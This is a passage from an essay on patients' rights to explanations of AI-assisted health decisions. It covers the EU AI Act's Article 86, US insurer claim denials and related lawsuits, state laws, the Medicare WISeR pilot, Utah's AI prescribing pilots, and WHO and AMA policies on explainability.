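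Patients will not get the Act's right to explanation along with these protections. In the European Commission's text, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices are high-risk under a different provision. Annex III does list some uses in health care, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, that insurers use to assess risks and set prices for health insurance, and that emergency services use to sort calls and patients by urgency. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

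If Peter were in a hospital in Vienna, he could not use Article 86 to ask about the sepsis alert. A woman could use it if a public authority refused her rehabilitation because of an eligibility score, and a man probably could if triage software put him at the back of an emergency department queue. The triage case is less certain because, according to RAPS, the Commission's draft guidelines acknowledge that triage software may also be a medical device. Read literally, Article 86 should still apply because Annex III lists this use, but the hospital might argue that device law governs it instead. The final guidelines should settle this.

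The data protection right that CK won in *Dun & Bradstreet* will seldom help Peter either, because a doctor makes the decision about his treatment. The ordinary rules on consent still require her to explain her diagnosis and the treatment she proposes.

A reasonable argument for this division is that Peter can question his doctor, while the woman who was refused rehabilitation may have only a letter. But the argument is weak when a hospital uses a medical device to allocate scarce treatment. Suppose the hospital uses a model's prediction to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, and this does not count as emergency triage. The family of the patient who is refused the bed has no right to an explanation under Article 86, although they would have a stronger claim to one than almost anyone the article covers.

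### When an insurer refuses to pay

Annex III covers how insurers price health policies, but apparently not how private insurers decide individual claims. In the United States, such decisions have led to lawsuits. Insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Under federal rules, most private health plans must give the patient a reason for the refusal and the meaning of any code they use. They must also explain the clinical judgement behind a finding that care is unnecessary, or offer to explain it free of charge. An insurer can therefore send a letter that gives a code and a phrase such as "not medically necessary", and explain its clinical judgement only if the patient asks.

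In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued Cigna, and others sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long people will need care after leaving hospital. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it used the tool's estimates to cut off payment against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against the company. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contract by using the tool to make decisions that its policy documents had said doctors and clinical staff would make, not whether anyone could explain the algorithm.

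Several states have written similar promises into law. In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Texas bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

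Requiring a human to make the decision achieves little if the human spends 1.2 seconds on it. California's insurance rules also require a clear explanation of each refusal, including the criteria and the clinical reasons. This is close to what defenders of justifiability want, and it has the same weakness. An insurer could refuse a longer stay because similar patients usually went home after two weeks, and then find a clinical criterion to cite. But the patient's doctor can at least dispute that criterion, which she cannot do with a code.

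According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals to approve care in advance in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older people. At least part of the refusal was overturned in 81.7% of those appeals. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often. But some of them must have been wrong too, and a patient who gets only a standard phrase as an explanation has little way of knowing that hers is one of them and worth appealing.

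Medicare itself is testing AI for approving care in advance, in a six-state pilot called WISeR. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators demanded improvements from four of the six companies involved, for problems including late decisions and apparently mistaken refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%.

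This shows that human review can make a large difference to patients, though it is not an error rate, since the AI may have passed cases on simply because they were difficult. Part of the companies' pay also comes from the money saved by refusals. Chan's participants avoided explanations when they had a financial reason to, so it would be unwise to rely on the companies to check their own decisions.

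### Prescribing under staged review

Utah is letting AI make some treatment decisions itself. In a pilot that began on 5 October, a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

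London would approve of much of this, because the state has limited the system to a narrow task and loosens supervision only as results come in. The first 500 patients are enough to reveal common mistakes. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of seeing none among those 500 would be less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). But if the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Review can also miss harm that appears only after weeks of treatment. These risks may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be a poor basis for trusting a system that prescribed heart drugs.

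An earlier pilot gave the AI less to decide. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, but only after a human doctor had issued the original prescription. If a patient asks why she is taking a drug, that doctor can give her reasons. After Nolla's first 100 patients, someone may start a treatment before any doctor has considered whether it suits him.

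It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will decide alone while a company physician is still listed as the prescriber. Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out the company's responsibility. Naming a physician who took no part in the decision may help an injured patient get compensation, but that physician cannot explain to her what happened.

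### The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association

The World Health Organization (WHO) made explainability one of its principles in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021). It wants AI to be explainable as far as possible, in terms suited to the recipient, whether a patient or a doctor. It accepts that explainability may have to be traded against accuracy, and it wants developers and hospitals to test systems rigorously in the settings where people will use them. The WHO also wants people to remain in control of medical decisions. Utah's system would meet that principle only in its first stage, if at all.

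The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, adopted a more specific policy in June 2025. It wants clinical AI tools to give explanations that doctors can interpret and act on. It also wants an independent body, such as a regulator or medical society, to decide whether a tool is explainable. The policy says explainability does not replace evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as results from clinical trials. The AMA also wants insurance decisions reviewed by qualified clinicians who have no incentive to refuse care. WISeR's payment scheme makes that condition hard to meet.

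The AMA has an interest in keeping doctors in charge, but its policy addresses the main weakness of the American exemption, which lets developers judge their own explanations. Under the AMA's policy, somebody else would judge them, and the developer would still have to show that the tool works. Meeting these requirements would be expensive, and probably unnecessary, for a program that only matches patients to published guidelines. The requirements are easier to justify for a program that learned its advice from past cases, since doctors often can't check the patterns it found. The WHO's principle is more useful to patients, since the AMA's policy is mainly about what doctors can understand. But the WHO cannot compel anyone to follow it, and a hospital that wanted to avoid explaining a system could say that it had explained as much as possible.
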